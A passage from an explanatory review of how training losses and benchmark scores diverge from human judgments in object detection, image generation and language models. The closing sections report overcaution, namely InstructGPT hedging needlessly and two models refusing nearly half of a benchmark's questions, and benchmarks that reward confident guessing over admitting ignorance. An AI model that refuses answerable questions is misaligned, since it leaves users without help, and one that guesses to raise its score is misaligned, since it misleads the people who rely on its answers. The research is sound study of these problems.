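Participants in these studies judged how well a box identified an object, and a different question could have led to different judgments. *Object Detection in Aerial Images in Scarce Data Regimes* (2023) showed people the annotated box in green and asked them to rate how well a red box located the object inside the green one. This wording may have led them to treat the tight green box as correct.

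Strafforello and colleagues limit their advice to boxes that people will look at, and consider a tight fit reasonable when another algorithm will use the box. *BREPS* (Moskalenko, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this from segmentation models, which take a box and return the exact outline of the object inside. Developers usually train and test these models with tight boxes. The researchers tested 15 of them on 25,000 boxes that 2,500 people had drawn by hand. Results for the same object varied widely from one person's box to another's, and tests with tight boxes overstated the models' quality. In some cases, moving a box by one pixel changed the outline considerably. Extra room that a viewer would welcome may therefore make such a model's outline less accurate.

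A robot gripper needs an object's centre and width to pick it up. Suppose a mug is 8 cm wide. If its box doubles in area around the same centre, the gripper still aims correctly but allows for a width of 11.3 cm, which may be more than it can open. If the box keeps its size but moves 2.7 cm sideways, the gripper aims near the rim. Both boxes have an IoU of 0.5 with the correct box. Some benchmarks already test position differently. For example, *Labels Are Not Perfect* (2020) notes that the driving benchmark nuScenes matches objects by the distance between their centres.

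Whether a larger box suits a radiologist depends on how she uses it. If it only directs her attention to a shadow on an X-ray, some margin does no harm and keeps the line off the tissue she wants to examine. If she measures a nodule by its box, enlarging the box to 1.5 times its area makes a 10 mm nodule measure 12.2 mm. Strafforello and colleagues name medical imaging as an application, but their participants judged everyday photographs.

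de Witte, Strafforello and van Gemert (2024), in *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?*, measured how well people did a job with the boxes. About 36 people per condition counted sea creatures in 30 aquarium images, with boxes or dots that the researchers had placed and then deliberately spoiled. Participants also filled in a questionnaire about how far they trusted the system.

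| What participants saw | Mean counting error | Seconds per image | Trust (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 3.7 | 18.6 | – |
| Accurate boxes | 1.5 | 17.0 | 63.7 |
| Boxes shifted to an IoU of 0.5 | 1.3 | 29.7 | 62.5 |
| As many stray boxes as real ones | 2.5 | 21.9 | 28.8 |
| Half the boxes missing | 2.2 | 17.9 | 23.9 |
| Dots at the centres | 0.7 | 15.8 | 57.7 |

Shifting the boxes made people slower but had no significant effect on their accuracy or trust, whereas missing and stray boxes reduced both. COCO's AP would rank missing boxes above shifted ones. AP is about 50 when half the boxes are missing and the rest are perfect, but at most 10 when all the boxes are shifted to an IoU of 0.5, because they meet at most one of its ten IoU cut-offs. People counted better with the shifted boxes and trusted them far more.

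Users counted most accurately with the dots, significantly better than with accurate boxes, but their trust in the dots was no higher. A developer who only asked users how they felt about the display could have missed that the dots worked better. The result applies to counting, where a mark only has to show that a creature is there.

### How annotators draw boxes and how far they disagree

Annotators are usually told to draw the tightest box that holds the object, so their boxes don't show which ones they would rather look at. They traditionally click on one corner of an imaginary rectangle and drag to the opposite corner. In *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation*, Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (2017) instead asked people to click on the highest, lowest, leftmost and rightmost points of the object's visible part. This took 7 seconds per box instead of about 35, with equally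 good results. Annotators first had to pass a test in which every click on five images had to land within a small margin of the right place. The boxes' mean IoU with the existing annotations was 0.75 in a trial without the test and 0.86 with it. Careless workers may explain much of that difference, but annotators evidently need training to draw boxes this tightly.

Even experts draw different boxes around the same object. Papadopoulos and colleagues compared two sets of expert annotations for the same objects in PASCAL VOC and found a mean IoU of 0.88, about what results from moving each coordinate by 4 pixels. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) took that figure into account when it required trainee annotators to reach 0.84. Agreement also depends on the object. In *MedSPOT* (2026), more than 98% of the boxes annotators drew around buttons and other elements of medical software had an IoU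 of at least 0.75 with each other. Two annotators of *ChildGaze* (2026), a dataset of children working together, had an average IoU of 0.89 on children's faces but only 0.66 and 0.69 on left and right hands. Size may be part of the reason, since an error of a few pixels lowers the IoU of a small box more than that of a large one.

At strict cut-offs, a benchmark would therefore mark many expert boxes as wrong. A second expert's box with an IoU of 0.88 fails at 0.90 and 0.95, and a typical box on a child's hand fails at six of the ten cut-offs. The boxes that people favoured, with about 1.2 times the annotated area, would be only slightly further from the annotation than a second expert's box. But people consistently prefer larger boxes, whereas differences between experts partly cancel out over many objects.

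*Label Convergence* (Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst, 2024) estimates how one annotator would score if another's boxes were the correct answers. Two people had independently annotated 5,000 images from LVIS, a dataset with over a thousand classes. On these images, the estimate was 62.6 to 67.5 mAP, and Co-DETR, a leading detector, scored 66.8. For chest X-rays annotated by several radiologists, the estimate was 44 to 50, even with a lenient overlap cut-off of 0.4. Much of the disagreement came from missed objects and different class labels, and mismatches increased as the cut-off rose.

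Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst treat these figures as an upper limit for detectors, but a detector could exceed them. They point out that it could learn the habits of the annotators who labelled most of the images, such as whether they include the drawer in a cupboard's box. It can also add doubtful boxes at low confidence with little or no penalty, whereas the researchers gave every human box the same confidence. Near or above the limit, a gain in mAP may mean only that the detector imitates the annotators more closely.

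There is some evidence that detection scores and human preferences disagree about object outlines. *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (2024) recounts a comparison between the Segment Anything Model (SAM) and ViTDet, a detector trained on COCO. People consistently rated SAM's outlines as better, but ViTDet had the higher AP on COCO. The paper also reports that the ranking of fifty detectors changed when they were tested again on a cleaned-up version of COCO's outlines.

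More careful annotation cannot settle every case, because some disagreements are about what the box should contain. When Papadopoulos and colleagues inspected 100 objects for which their boxes and the PASCAL ones overlapped poorly, they couldn't tell which was better in 56% of cases. *Benchmarking a Benchmark* (2023), which re-annotated COCO, recommends deriving annotation instructions from a real-world task. Annotators could be told how much room to leave around a small object in photographs that people will look at, and to leave none if the boxes are for a robot gripper.

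## Working out what image-generation training rewards

Object detectors are trained on images with one annotated box per object, and a predicted box that is a few pixels off is usually still useful. In image generation, many different pictures are correct for the same request. "A car parked outside a house" fits a red car as well as a blue one, but each training example pairs its caption with a single photograph. What a loss rewards therefore depends on how it treats the other correct pictures.

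### Squared error on pixels

The simplest loss compares the generated picture with the training photograph pixel by pixel and adds up the squared differences. Suppose half the photographs with a certain caption show a red car, the other half show the same car in blue, and nothing in the generator's input indicates which one its picture will be compared with. Computers store a colour as amounts of red, green and blue from 0 to 255, so red is (255, 0, 0) and blue is (0, 0, 255). The table gives the loss for one pixel on the car's door.

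| Generated colour | Loss if the photograph is red | Loss if it is blue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 130,050 | 65,025 |
| Blue | 130,050 | 0 | 65,025 |
| Purple (127.5, 0, 127.5) | 32,513 | 32,513 | 32,513 |

Purple has half the average loss of either real colour, although none of the photographs shows a purple car. In general, the guess with the lowest average squared error is always the mean of the possible answers. This is because the average squared error of any guess equals its squared distance from the mean, plus a term for the spread of the answers, which the guess doesn't affect.

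The same averaging blurs edges. If the edge of a white car could fall anywhere in a strip ten pixels wide, the mean of the possible photographs fades from white to the background color across that strip.

Averaging did little harm for boxes, since a width of 100 pixels is a reasonable answer if the correct width is either 90 or 110. It is a bigger problem for image generation because the average of two good pictures is usually not a good picture.

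Switching to absolute differences doesn't solve the problem. Red, blue and purple then all have an average loss of 255. If 60% of the photographs showed red cars, pure red would have the lowest loss and the generator would never draw a blue car.

### Predicting noise in small steps

Diffusion models, the kind of generator behind Stable Diffusion and many other systems, also train on a squared error, but they predict noise instead of the picture. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the version that later work built on. Each training step goes as follows:

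1. Pick a training image x₀ and a noise level t between 1 and 1,000.
2. Draw random noise ε, with one number for every colour value in the image, and mix the two: x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε. The constant ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 at the lowest noise level to nearly 0 at the highest.
3. Give the network x_t and t, and let it predict the noise. The loss is ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², where ε_θ is the prediction.
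4. Adjust the parameters by gradient descent.

In text-to-image models, the network also receives the caption. To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise and works down through the noise levels. At each level it subtracts a small part of the predicted noise and then, except at the last level, adds a little fresh noise.

The network's best prediction is still an average, because many clean pictures could lie behind the same noisy one. If the software removed all the predicted noise in a single step, it would get the purple car. Small steps avoid this, as a simplified case shows. Let +1 stand for red, −1 for blue and 0 for purple, and write a for √ᾱ_t, the weight of the clean colour in the mixture. For a noisy value x, the best estimate of the clean colour is tanh(ax / (1 − a²)). With x = 0.5 it comes to:

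| Weight of the clean colour (a) | Best estimate of the clean colour |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 |

When the noise is heavy, the estimate is close to purple. But the software moves only slightly towards it, and the fresh noise pushes the value towards red or blue at random. As the noise gets lighter, a value on the red side becomes stronger evidence of a red car, so the estimate moves towards red and the remaining steps follow it. Over many runs, about half the cars come out red and half blue.

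Ho and colleagues give the mathematical reason for small steps. If each step adds only a little Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, a Gaussian also describes the step that reverses it, so the network only needs to predict that Gaussian's mean. A long chain of these Gaussian steps can represent "red or blue but not purple", which a single Gaussian can't.

With the lowest possible loss and enough steps, the model would produce each kind of image, including bad ones, as often as it occurs in the training data. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes drew cats with their heads cut off, probably because the training software cropped photographs at random to make them all the same shape. Enlarging small photographs can likewise teach a model to produce blurry ones, but discarding everything under 256 pixels would have removed 39% of the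 researchers' data.

*SDXL: Improving Latent Diffusion Models for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* kept the loss and the images but gave the network two more inputs, the original size of each photograph and the position of the crop. Anyone generating a picture can then set these inputs to the values for a large, uncropped photograph. The model still learns what badly cropped photographs look like, but it no longer has to produce them when someone wants the whole subject in the frame.

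A model that perfectly matched the distribution of a finite training set would only make copies, because that distribution contains nothing but the training images. Networks usually match it much less closely, but Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, found copied training images in the output of various generators, particularly those trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures.

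### Likelihood and the look of samples

The diffusion loss comes from the more traditional goal of giving real images a high probability, or likelihood. Researchers often report this in bits per dimension, where lower is better. This is the number of bits a compression program based on the model would need for each colour value.

Ho and colleagues derived an upper limit on this number that is a weighted sum of squared noise errors. An error at the second-lowest noise level has about 27 times the weight of an equal error at the highest, given their noise levels and one of the two variance settings they tried. They then dropped the weights, so errors on heavily noised images counted for relatively more in training. FID, which the next part explains, measures how closely a set of generated images resembles real ones, and lower is better. On CIFAR-10, the two versions compared as follows:

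| Training loss | Bits per dimension | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted, from the likelihood | at most 3.70 | 13.51 |
| Unweighted | at most 3.75 | 3.17 |

The unweighted loss gave much better samples and a slightly worse likelihood. The researchers judged the samples by automatic scores and by eye, without surveying viewers, but their explanation doesn't depend on taste. In the model with the best samples, more than half of the bits described differences too small for anyone looking at the pictures to notice, averaging less than one brightness level on the scale from 0 to 255. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) notes that other researchers widely adopted the unweighted loss.

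Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, had already shown how far likelihood and visible quality can come apart. Suppose a good model gives a real image x the probability p(x). Now build a bad model that outputs pure noise 99% of the time and uses the good model for the other 1%. If the noise source gives x the probability q(x), the bad model gives it 0.01p(x) + 0.99q(x). The second term can't be negative, so

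log[0.01p(x) + 0.99q(x)] ≥ log[0.01p(x)] = log p(x) − log 100

The bad model therefore loses at most log 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), per image. That limit doesn't depend on the image's size, whereas the log-likelihood grows with the number of pixels. Theis and colleagues note that models can differ by thousands of nats even on CIFAR-10.

The loss is also tiny on the scale in the table. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, so 4.6 nats is about 0.002 bits per value. A model with a figure of 3.70 would rise to at most 3.702 if it emitted noise 99% of the time. Dropping the weights improved the pictures but raised the figure by 0.05, so someone choosing by these numbers alone would prefer the model that nearly always produces noise.

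A model can also produce convincing pictures while giving new photographs a very low likelihood. This happens when it stores its training photographs and returns them with imperceptible changes.

Likelihood is still a good measure for some uses. When a program fills in a damaged corner of a real photograph, the undamaged part already rules out pure noise, so the bad model would do almost as well as the good one. Likelihood also suits compression, where every plausible image needs a reasonable probability. Judging the images a model generates requires a different measure, and *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) uses the same noise argument to call for scores that check samples one at a time.

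### Fréchet Inception Distance

The usual score for generated pictures, Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares whole sets of images. The software runs a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception-V3, a network trained to sort the photographs in the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. For each image it records 2,048 numbers, called features, from one of the network's last layers. It then calculates the mean μ of the features in each set and their covariance Σ, which describes how much they vary and which of them vary together:

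FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

The subscripts stand for real and generated, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the real images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A generated set with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 gets an FID of 1. A set with a mean of 5 gets the same FID if its standard deviation is 1, which makes its images too alike, or 3, which makes them too varied. A shop that needs one picture of a sofa may not mind if the generator's sofas are all alike, but a publisher illustrating a book on furniture would.

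Two sets of images can also have the same feature mean and covariance and otherwise have nothing in common. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) adjusted the pixels of 512 small images of random noise until the mean and covariance of their features approached those of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, while a set of real photographs scored 58.6. Such a small sample inflates the figure for the real photographs, and an ordinary generator wouldn't produce images like these. But the experiment shows that a set can get a good FID without containing any recognisable objects.

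FID doesn't use the prompts either. A generator that drew cats for dog prompts and dogs for cat prompts would have the same FID as one that got every prompt right, if there were equal numbers of each.

The feature network, Inception-V3, also affects the distance in unexpected ways. Stein and colleagues mapped which parts of an image affected the distance most. In portraits, these parts were typically outside the face, and in bedrooms they belonged to a single object. Inception-V3 was trained to distinguish ImageNet's classes, so features that don't help with that may have little effect on the distance.

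Finally, FID depends on which real images researchers compare the generated images with. Ho and colleagues reported an FID of 3.17 on CIFAR-10, which they measured against the training images, as was customary. The same model scored 5.24 against the test images.

### How FID compares with people's choices

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, tested FID on text-to-image models. They took 100 captions from COCO and generated a picture for each with nine models (three networks at three settings each). Human raters ranked the nine pictures for each caption, and the researchers compared how often each model won with how it ranked by FID. The correlation was −0.900, so the models people liked best tended to have the worst FID. The correlation for PickScore, a network the researchers had trained on people's choices between images, was 0.917. The raters were friends and colleagues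 of the researchers, and nine models is a small sample, but a score unrelated to human taste would have had a correlation near zero.

The SDXL user study found a similar mismatch. Participants chose their favourite among pictures made by four models, and the two versions of SDXL won 48.44% and 36.93% of the time, against 7.91% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 6.71% for version 2.1. Podell and colleagues report that neither FID nor CLIP score, which estimates how well a picture fits its caption, reflected the improvement.

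Stein and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on a narrower question. More than 1,000 paid participants looked at single images, either real or from one of 41 generators, and decided whether each was real. They gave 207,000 answers. The researchers considered a generator more realistic the more often people mistook its images for photographs. None of the existing scores the researchers tested correlated strongly with these judgements. On three of the four datasets, diffusion models fooled people most often, yet FID frequently ranked them below generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generator.

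These studies suggest different causes. Kirstain and colleagues suspected the guidance scale, the setting they had varied, since higher values give more vivid pictures that look less like COCO's photographs. Stein and colleagues blamed Inception-V3. When they replaced it with DINOv2, a network trained on images without class labels, the discrepancy with their participants went away. But their participants judged realism, and people can find a picture more attractive than a photograph even when it looks less real.

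A better feature network solves only part of the problem with FID. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 15 to 50 steps and compared them with six reference datasets. They estimated quality with ImageReward, another network trained on human choices. As estimated quality rose, FID improved on two datasets of faces but got worse on COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, which contain varied scenes. The results still depended on the dataset when they used DINOv2 as the feature network.

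Their explanation is that in varied collections FID mostly tracks how much of the variety the generated images cover, while for faces it mostly tracks how closely individual images resemble real ones. This fits their measurements, but they studied only one generator and used no human raters.

*BAFIS* (2026), a study of how text-to-image models depict people in different occupations, also found that FID contradicted its human votes. Even so, *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) describes FID as the most popular automatic score. Researchers now often report it alongside others. *Posterior Matching Distillation* (2026), for example, uses six scores:

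| Score | How it is calculated |
|---|---|
| GenEval | An object detector checks 553 prompts for the right objects, numbers, colours and positions |
| DPG-Bench | A vision-language model answers yes/no questions about images for 1,065 prompts |
| CLIP score | Similarity between the features of the image and those of its caption |
| PickScore and HPSv3 | Networks trained on human choices rate each image for its prompt |
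| FID | Distance between 10,000 generated images and 10,000 COCO photographs |

The measures in the first four rows take account of the prompt, which FID ignores, but they may still differ from human judgments. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson had more than 40 AI researchers compare pairs of images on overall quality and six separate attributes. Overall ratings correlated strongly with aesthetics but only weakly with whether the right objects were present, which is a large part of what GenEval checks. PickScore correlated with the overall ratings at 0.50 and the language model GPT-4o at 0.46, so both were useful but far from interchangeable with a human rater.

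These raters hadn't written the prompts and didn't need the pictures for anything. Someone who needs a picture of three mugs for a product page would presumably object to one showing four. *MIBE* (2026) tested twelve automatic measures, including PickScore and an earlier version of HPS, on pictures with several specified subjects and found that they agreed only weakly with people's judgments.

### Guidance

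The guidance scale that Kirstain and colleagues suspected is a setting that users or engineers choose when they generate pictures. It leaves the trained parameters alone. Engineers prepare for it by leaving out the caption in some training examples, so that the same network can predict noise with or without one. At each step of generation, the software makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

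guided prediction = ε_without + w · (ε_with − ε_without)

Here w is the guidance scale, and w = 1 gives the ordinary prediction with the caption. If the network predicts 0.2 for a colour value without the caption and 0.3 with it, a scale of 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. The method is called classifier-free guidance because earlier versions needed a separate classifier to steer the picture towards the caption.

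Exaggerating the caption's influence makes the pictures more alike. Suppose half of all photographed cars are red and half are blue, but 80% of those captioned "sports car" are red, a ratio of 4 to 1. Guidance roughly raises this ratio to the power w. At w = 3 the ratio is 64 to 1, so about 98% of the generated sports cars are red, and at w = 7.5 it is more than 30,000 to 1. Real samplers follow this rule only approximately, but Chen measured the same trend in the image generator DiT-XL/2, whose images were more varied than real ones at low guidance and less varied at high guidance.

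Users of the app that Kirstain and colleagues built generated pictures from their own prompts and picked the better of two. They usually preferred images made with a guidance scale of 9 to those made with a scale of 3. The researchers used 7.5 to generate pictures for a later test. Lee and Pak also used 7.5, and Podell and colleagues used 8 for their sample pictures.

All these values are far from w = 1, where sampling targets the distribution that the loss rewards. FID measured against COCO penalises this departure, but the raters had no reason to want pictures that resembled COCO. Tuning the guidance scale for the lowest FID could easily produce pictures that users like less. Lee and Pak cite a 2025 study in which tuning a generation setting for FID gave the worst image quality as measured by ImageReward.

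Votes on single pictures have the opposite weakness, since a voter who sees one sports car from each model can't tell that one of the models draws them all in red. In the English-language votes that *BAFIS* collected, Midjourney v6.1 came first and DALL-E 3 did poorly, but DALL-E 3 did consistently better on the gender and ethnicity distributions of the people it depicted. The votes might be enough for a magazine that needs one portrait of a doctor, but a textbook publisher that needs fifty should also look at the distributions.

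Because the scale is only a setting, the same trained model can serve both kinds of use. A designer can generate twenty drafts at a low scale to see different ideas, then raise it for the final picture.

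## Working out what language-model training and tests reward

A request to a language model, like a request for a picture, usually has many acceptable answers. The training text contains some of them, along with many wrong ones. Developers first train the model to predict this text, which is called pretraining, and then adjust it to follow instructions. Pretraining uses the same cross-entropy loss that Pix2seq used for box coordinates, except that the correct token is the next one in the text.

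### Matching the training text

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write the average loss as

L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)]

where x is a piece of text drawn from the training distribution p, p̂(x) is the probability the model gives it, and E stands for the average. The loss is lowest at p̂ = p, when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text, whether or not the text is true.

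Suppose 70% of the sentences that begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 30% with "Sydney". The table gives the average loss on the next word for four models.

| Probability of "Canberra" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 |

The model that almost always gives the right answer has more than twice the loss of the one that answers "Sydney" 30% of the time. A network also responds to the surrounding text, so it may learn that "Sydney" appears mostly in hasty forum posts. It would then still give the wrong answer, mostly to people whose prompts read like those posts.

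Some errors would remain even if the false sentences were removed. Suppose the text always follows "her birthday is" with a date, and a user asks about someone whose birthday the model hasn't learned. A model that gives each of the 365 dates the same probability has an expected loss of ln 365 ≈ 5.90. A model that puts 90% on "I don't know" and splits the rest equally among the dates has an expected loss of ln 3,650 ≈ 8.20. Training minimises loss, so it favours the first model, which always names a date and is wrong 364 times in 365.

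Kalai and colleagues prove a general version of this. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often it is right. Minimising cross-entropy tends to produce calibrated models. Later training doesn't remove all such errors. When the researchers asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

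Cross-entropy also ignores how serious an error is, just as it ignored the distance between coordinates in Pix2seq. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that it doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym. If a summary in the training data says that a drug "lowered" blood pressure, two models that give "lowered" the same probability have the same loss on that word, even if one gives the remaining probability to "reduced" and the other gives it to "raised".

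Someone who types a question wants an answer, but a model trained to predict text may instead produce something else that could follow the question on a web page. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained only to predict text. The researchers showed it a short program and asked what a list named C was for. GPT-3 wrote four possible answers, labelled A to D, and stopped, which would be a natural continuation on a page of quiz questions. The researchers picked this prompt to illustrate the problem, though GPT-3 answered the question about half the time.

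### Two early comparisons with people's choices

Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarize posts from Reddit, using 123,169 posts that each came with a summary by the person who posted it. Some models learned only to predict those summaries. For others, the researchers hired people to choose the better of two summaries, trained a reward model on these choices, and used reinforcement learning to raise the reward. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the ones the posters wrote 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to predict summaries. The models trained on human choices wrote longer summaries, but correcting for length lowered how often people preferred them by only about 5 percentage points.

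The usual automatic score for summaries was ROUGE, which counts the words or word sequences that a summary shares with a reference. One of the posts came from a man who was nervous about his first ever date, a trip to the beach. The model trained on prediction and the model trained on human choices each wrote a summary that shares 11 of the reference's 21 words, so the simplest version of ROUGE gives them equal scores for how much of the reference they cover. If the score also accounts for length, the prediction-trained model's summary does slightly better. But only the other summary mentions that this is his first ever date, which is presumably why he wanted advice.

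When shown pairs of summaries from the prediction-trained models, people chose the one with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. For pairs from the models trained on human choices, this fell to about 50%, no better than chance, while the reward model still picked the preferred summary 62% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so perfect agreement was not possible. The probability that a prediction-trained model gave to each summary, which its training had raised, matched people's choices no better than ROUGE did.

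The researchers also generated several summaries and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. As they generated more candidates, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than when they used the reward model to choose.

Ouyang and colleagues applied the same method to general instructions and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked various models' answers, mostly for prompts that OpenAI's customers had submitted. On prompts from other customers, raters preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 received examples of how to respond.

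Loss and human preference also moved in opposite directions in the InstructGPT study. When the researchers trained GPT-3 on the contractors' example answers, its loss on held-out examples stopped improving after one pass through the data. They still trained it for sixteen passes, because further training raised both the reward model's score and people's ratings.

Training on standard test tasks was a poor substitute for training on people's choices. Ouyang and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, both large collections of public language tasks with instructions. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN copy 78% of the time and to the T0 copy 79% of the time. They note that such collections favour tasks that are easy to score, like classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while writing and brainstorming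 made up about 57%.

These were the preferences of the raters, who hadn't written most of the prompts and often had to guess what the customer wanted. The researchers had also told the raters to reward expressions of uncertainty, and suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome.

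Since then, preference training has become a routine stage of development. All four families of open models that Moon (2026) studied in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* had been trained first on example answers and then on preferences. This stage doesn't always encourage hedging. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident answers, so a reward model can favour guessing too. Researchers still use ROUGE, but *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* lists it among the scores that fail to capture factual consistency.

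### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations, or plausible false statements, remain common after pretraining partly because of how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model has a 20% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing has the higher average score whenever the guess has any chance of being right, so developers who tune a model for these benchmarks, or pick the version with the highest score, will tend to end up with one that guesses.

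Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both reliably answer 60 correctly and have a 20% chance of getting each of the other 40 right by guessing. The first answers "I don't know" to those 40 and scores 60. The second guesses and scores about 68, with about 32 false answers that the total doesn't show. If the test deducted 3 points for each wrong answer, the first would still score 60 and the second would drop to about 68 − 96 = −28.

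With that penalty, a guess at 20% confidence scores 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 on average, so abstaining, which always scores 0, is better. More generally, if a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, answering has a higher average score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above t. The table gives the average score for answering at four levels of confidence.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | 20% sure | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
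|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 90% | −7.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA (science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, but under its instructions the model may still score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that four other widely used benchmarks also give no credit for declining to answer. It adds that the incentive to guess is stronger in multiple-choice tests than in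 open-answer tests, because a random pick among four options earns 0.25 points on average, while a blind guess at an open answer is almost never right.

The mathematics proves which behaviour gets the highest expected score, but it doesn't measure how far developers' pursuit of scores has actually made models guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that GPT-5 still hallucinates, but significantly less. This improvement came while the main benchmarks graded as before. Some of it may come from the model knowing more answers, but benchmark grading evidently doesn't prevent developers from reducing hallucinations.

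The right penalty also depends on the user. Kalai and colleagues would ideally match it to the harm a wrong answer does, but they consider this impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the people involved. Someone stuck on a crossword would welcome a guess with a 20% chance of being right. A programmer who tests every suggested fix loses a few minutes on a bad one. A wrong answer about a dose could do a patient much more harm, so even a penalty of 9 may be too small.

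### Tests that credit abstention

Several recent tests subtract points for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) subtracts one point for each. It has 6,000 questions in six fields, such as law and health, according to *Beyond Confidence* (2026). *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) subtracts four points per wrong answer in a test of commercial systems that look up documents before they answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models with several penalties, up to 100 points in the example it prints.

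| Test | Wrong answer | Answering pays above | What the prompt tells the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 0 | 0% | Usually nothing |
| *AA-Omniscience* | −1 | 50% | Admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer |
| *Why RAGs Hallucinate* | −4 | 80% | Nothing about the scoring |
| *Honesty over Accuracy* | −100 in one version | 99% | The exact points |

*KGHaluBench* (2026) shows that two models with the same accuracy can give wrong answers at very different rates. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described 38.80% of the benchmark's subjects correctly, but Llama gave a false description 30.00% of the time and Gemma 58.67%, because Llama declined to answer far more often. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer would give Llama a score of about 9 out of 100 and Gemma about −20.

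Declining too often is also a problem. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each refused to answer nearly half of the same benchmark's questions, which *KGHaluBench* says severely limits their usefulness. The paper recommends that models at least point the user to a reliable source when they decline.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the prompt and adding it to the main benchmarks instead of building more specialised tests. A model could then be cautious when the penalty is high and guess when it is low. The journal version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), calls such tests "open rubric" evaluations. By Moon's account, the researchers tried this method on four leading models. All four abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% each scored lower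 than it would have by answering "I don't know" to every question.

Moon's own experiments, on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, suggest that smaller models hardly use the threshold. With the rule stated at a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", this rose to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models were responding to the explicit option to abstain and ignoring the penalty for a wrong answer. If a benchmark reported only how often they abstained, readers could easily mistake this for good judgement.

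A model might ignore the threshold because it can't tell how likely it is to be right. To test this, Moon showed the models a candidate answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The models only had to compare two numbers, but their choices still barely depended on the threshold. Larger models can also misjudge when to abstain. Moon cites a study by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions with a threshold of just 10%.

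Alternatively, a separate program can estimate the chance that the model's answer is right and withhold the answer if that chance is below the threshold. Moon found that this worked better than the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50%, but worse at 75% when the program was trained on one set of questions and used on another.

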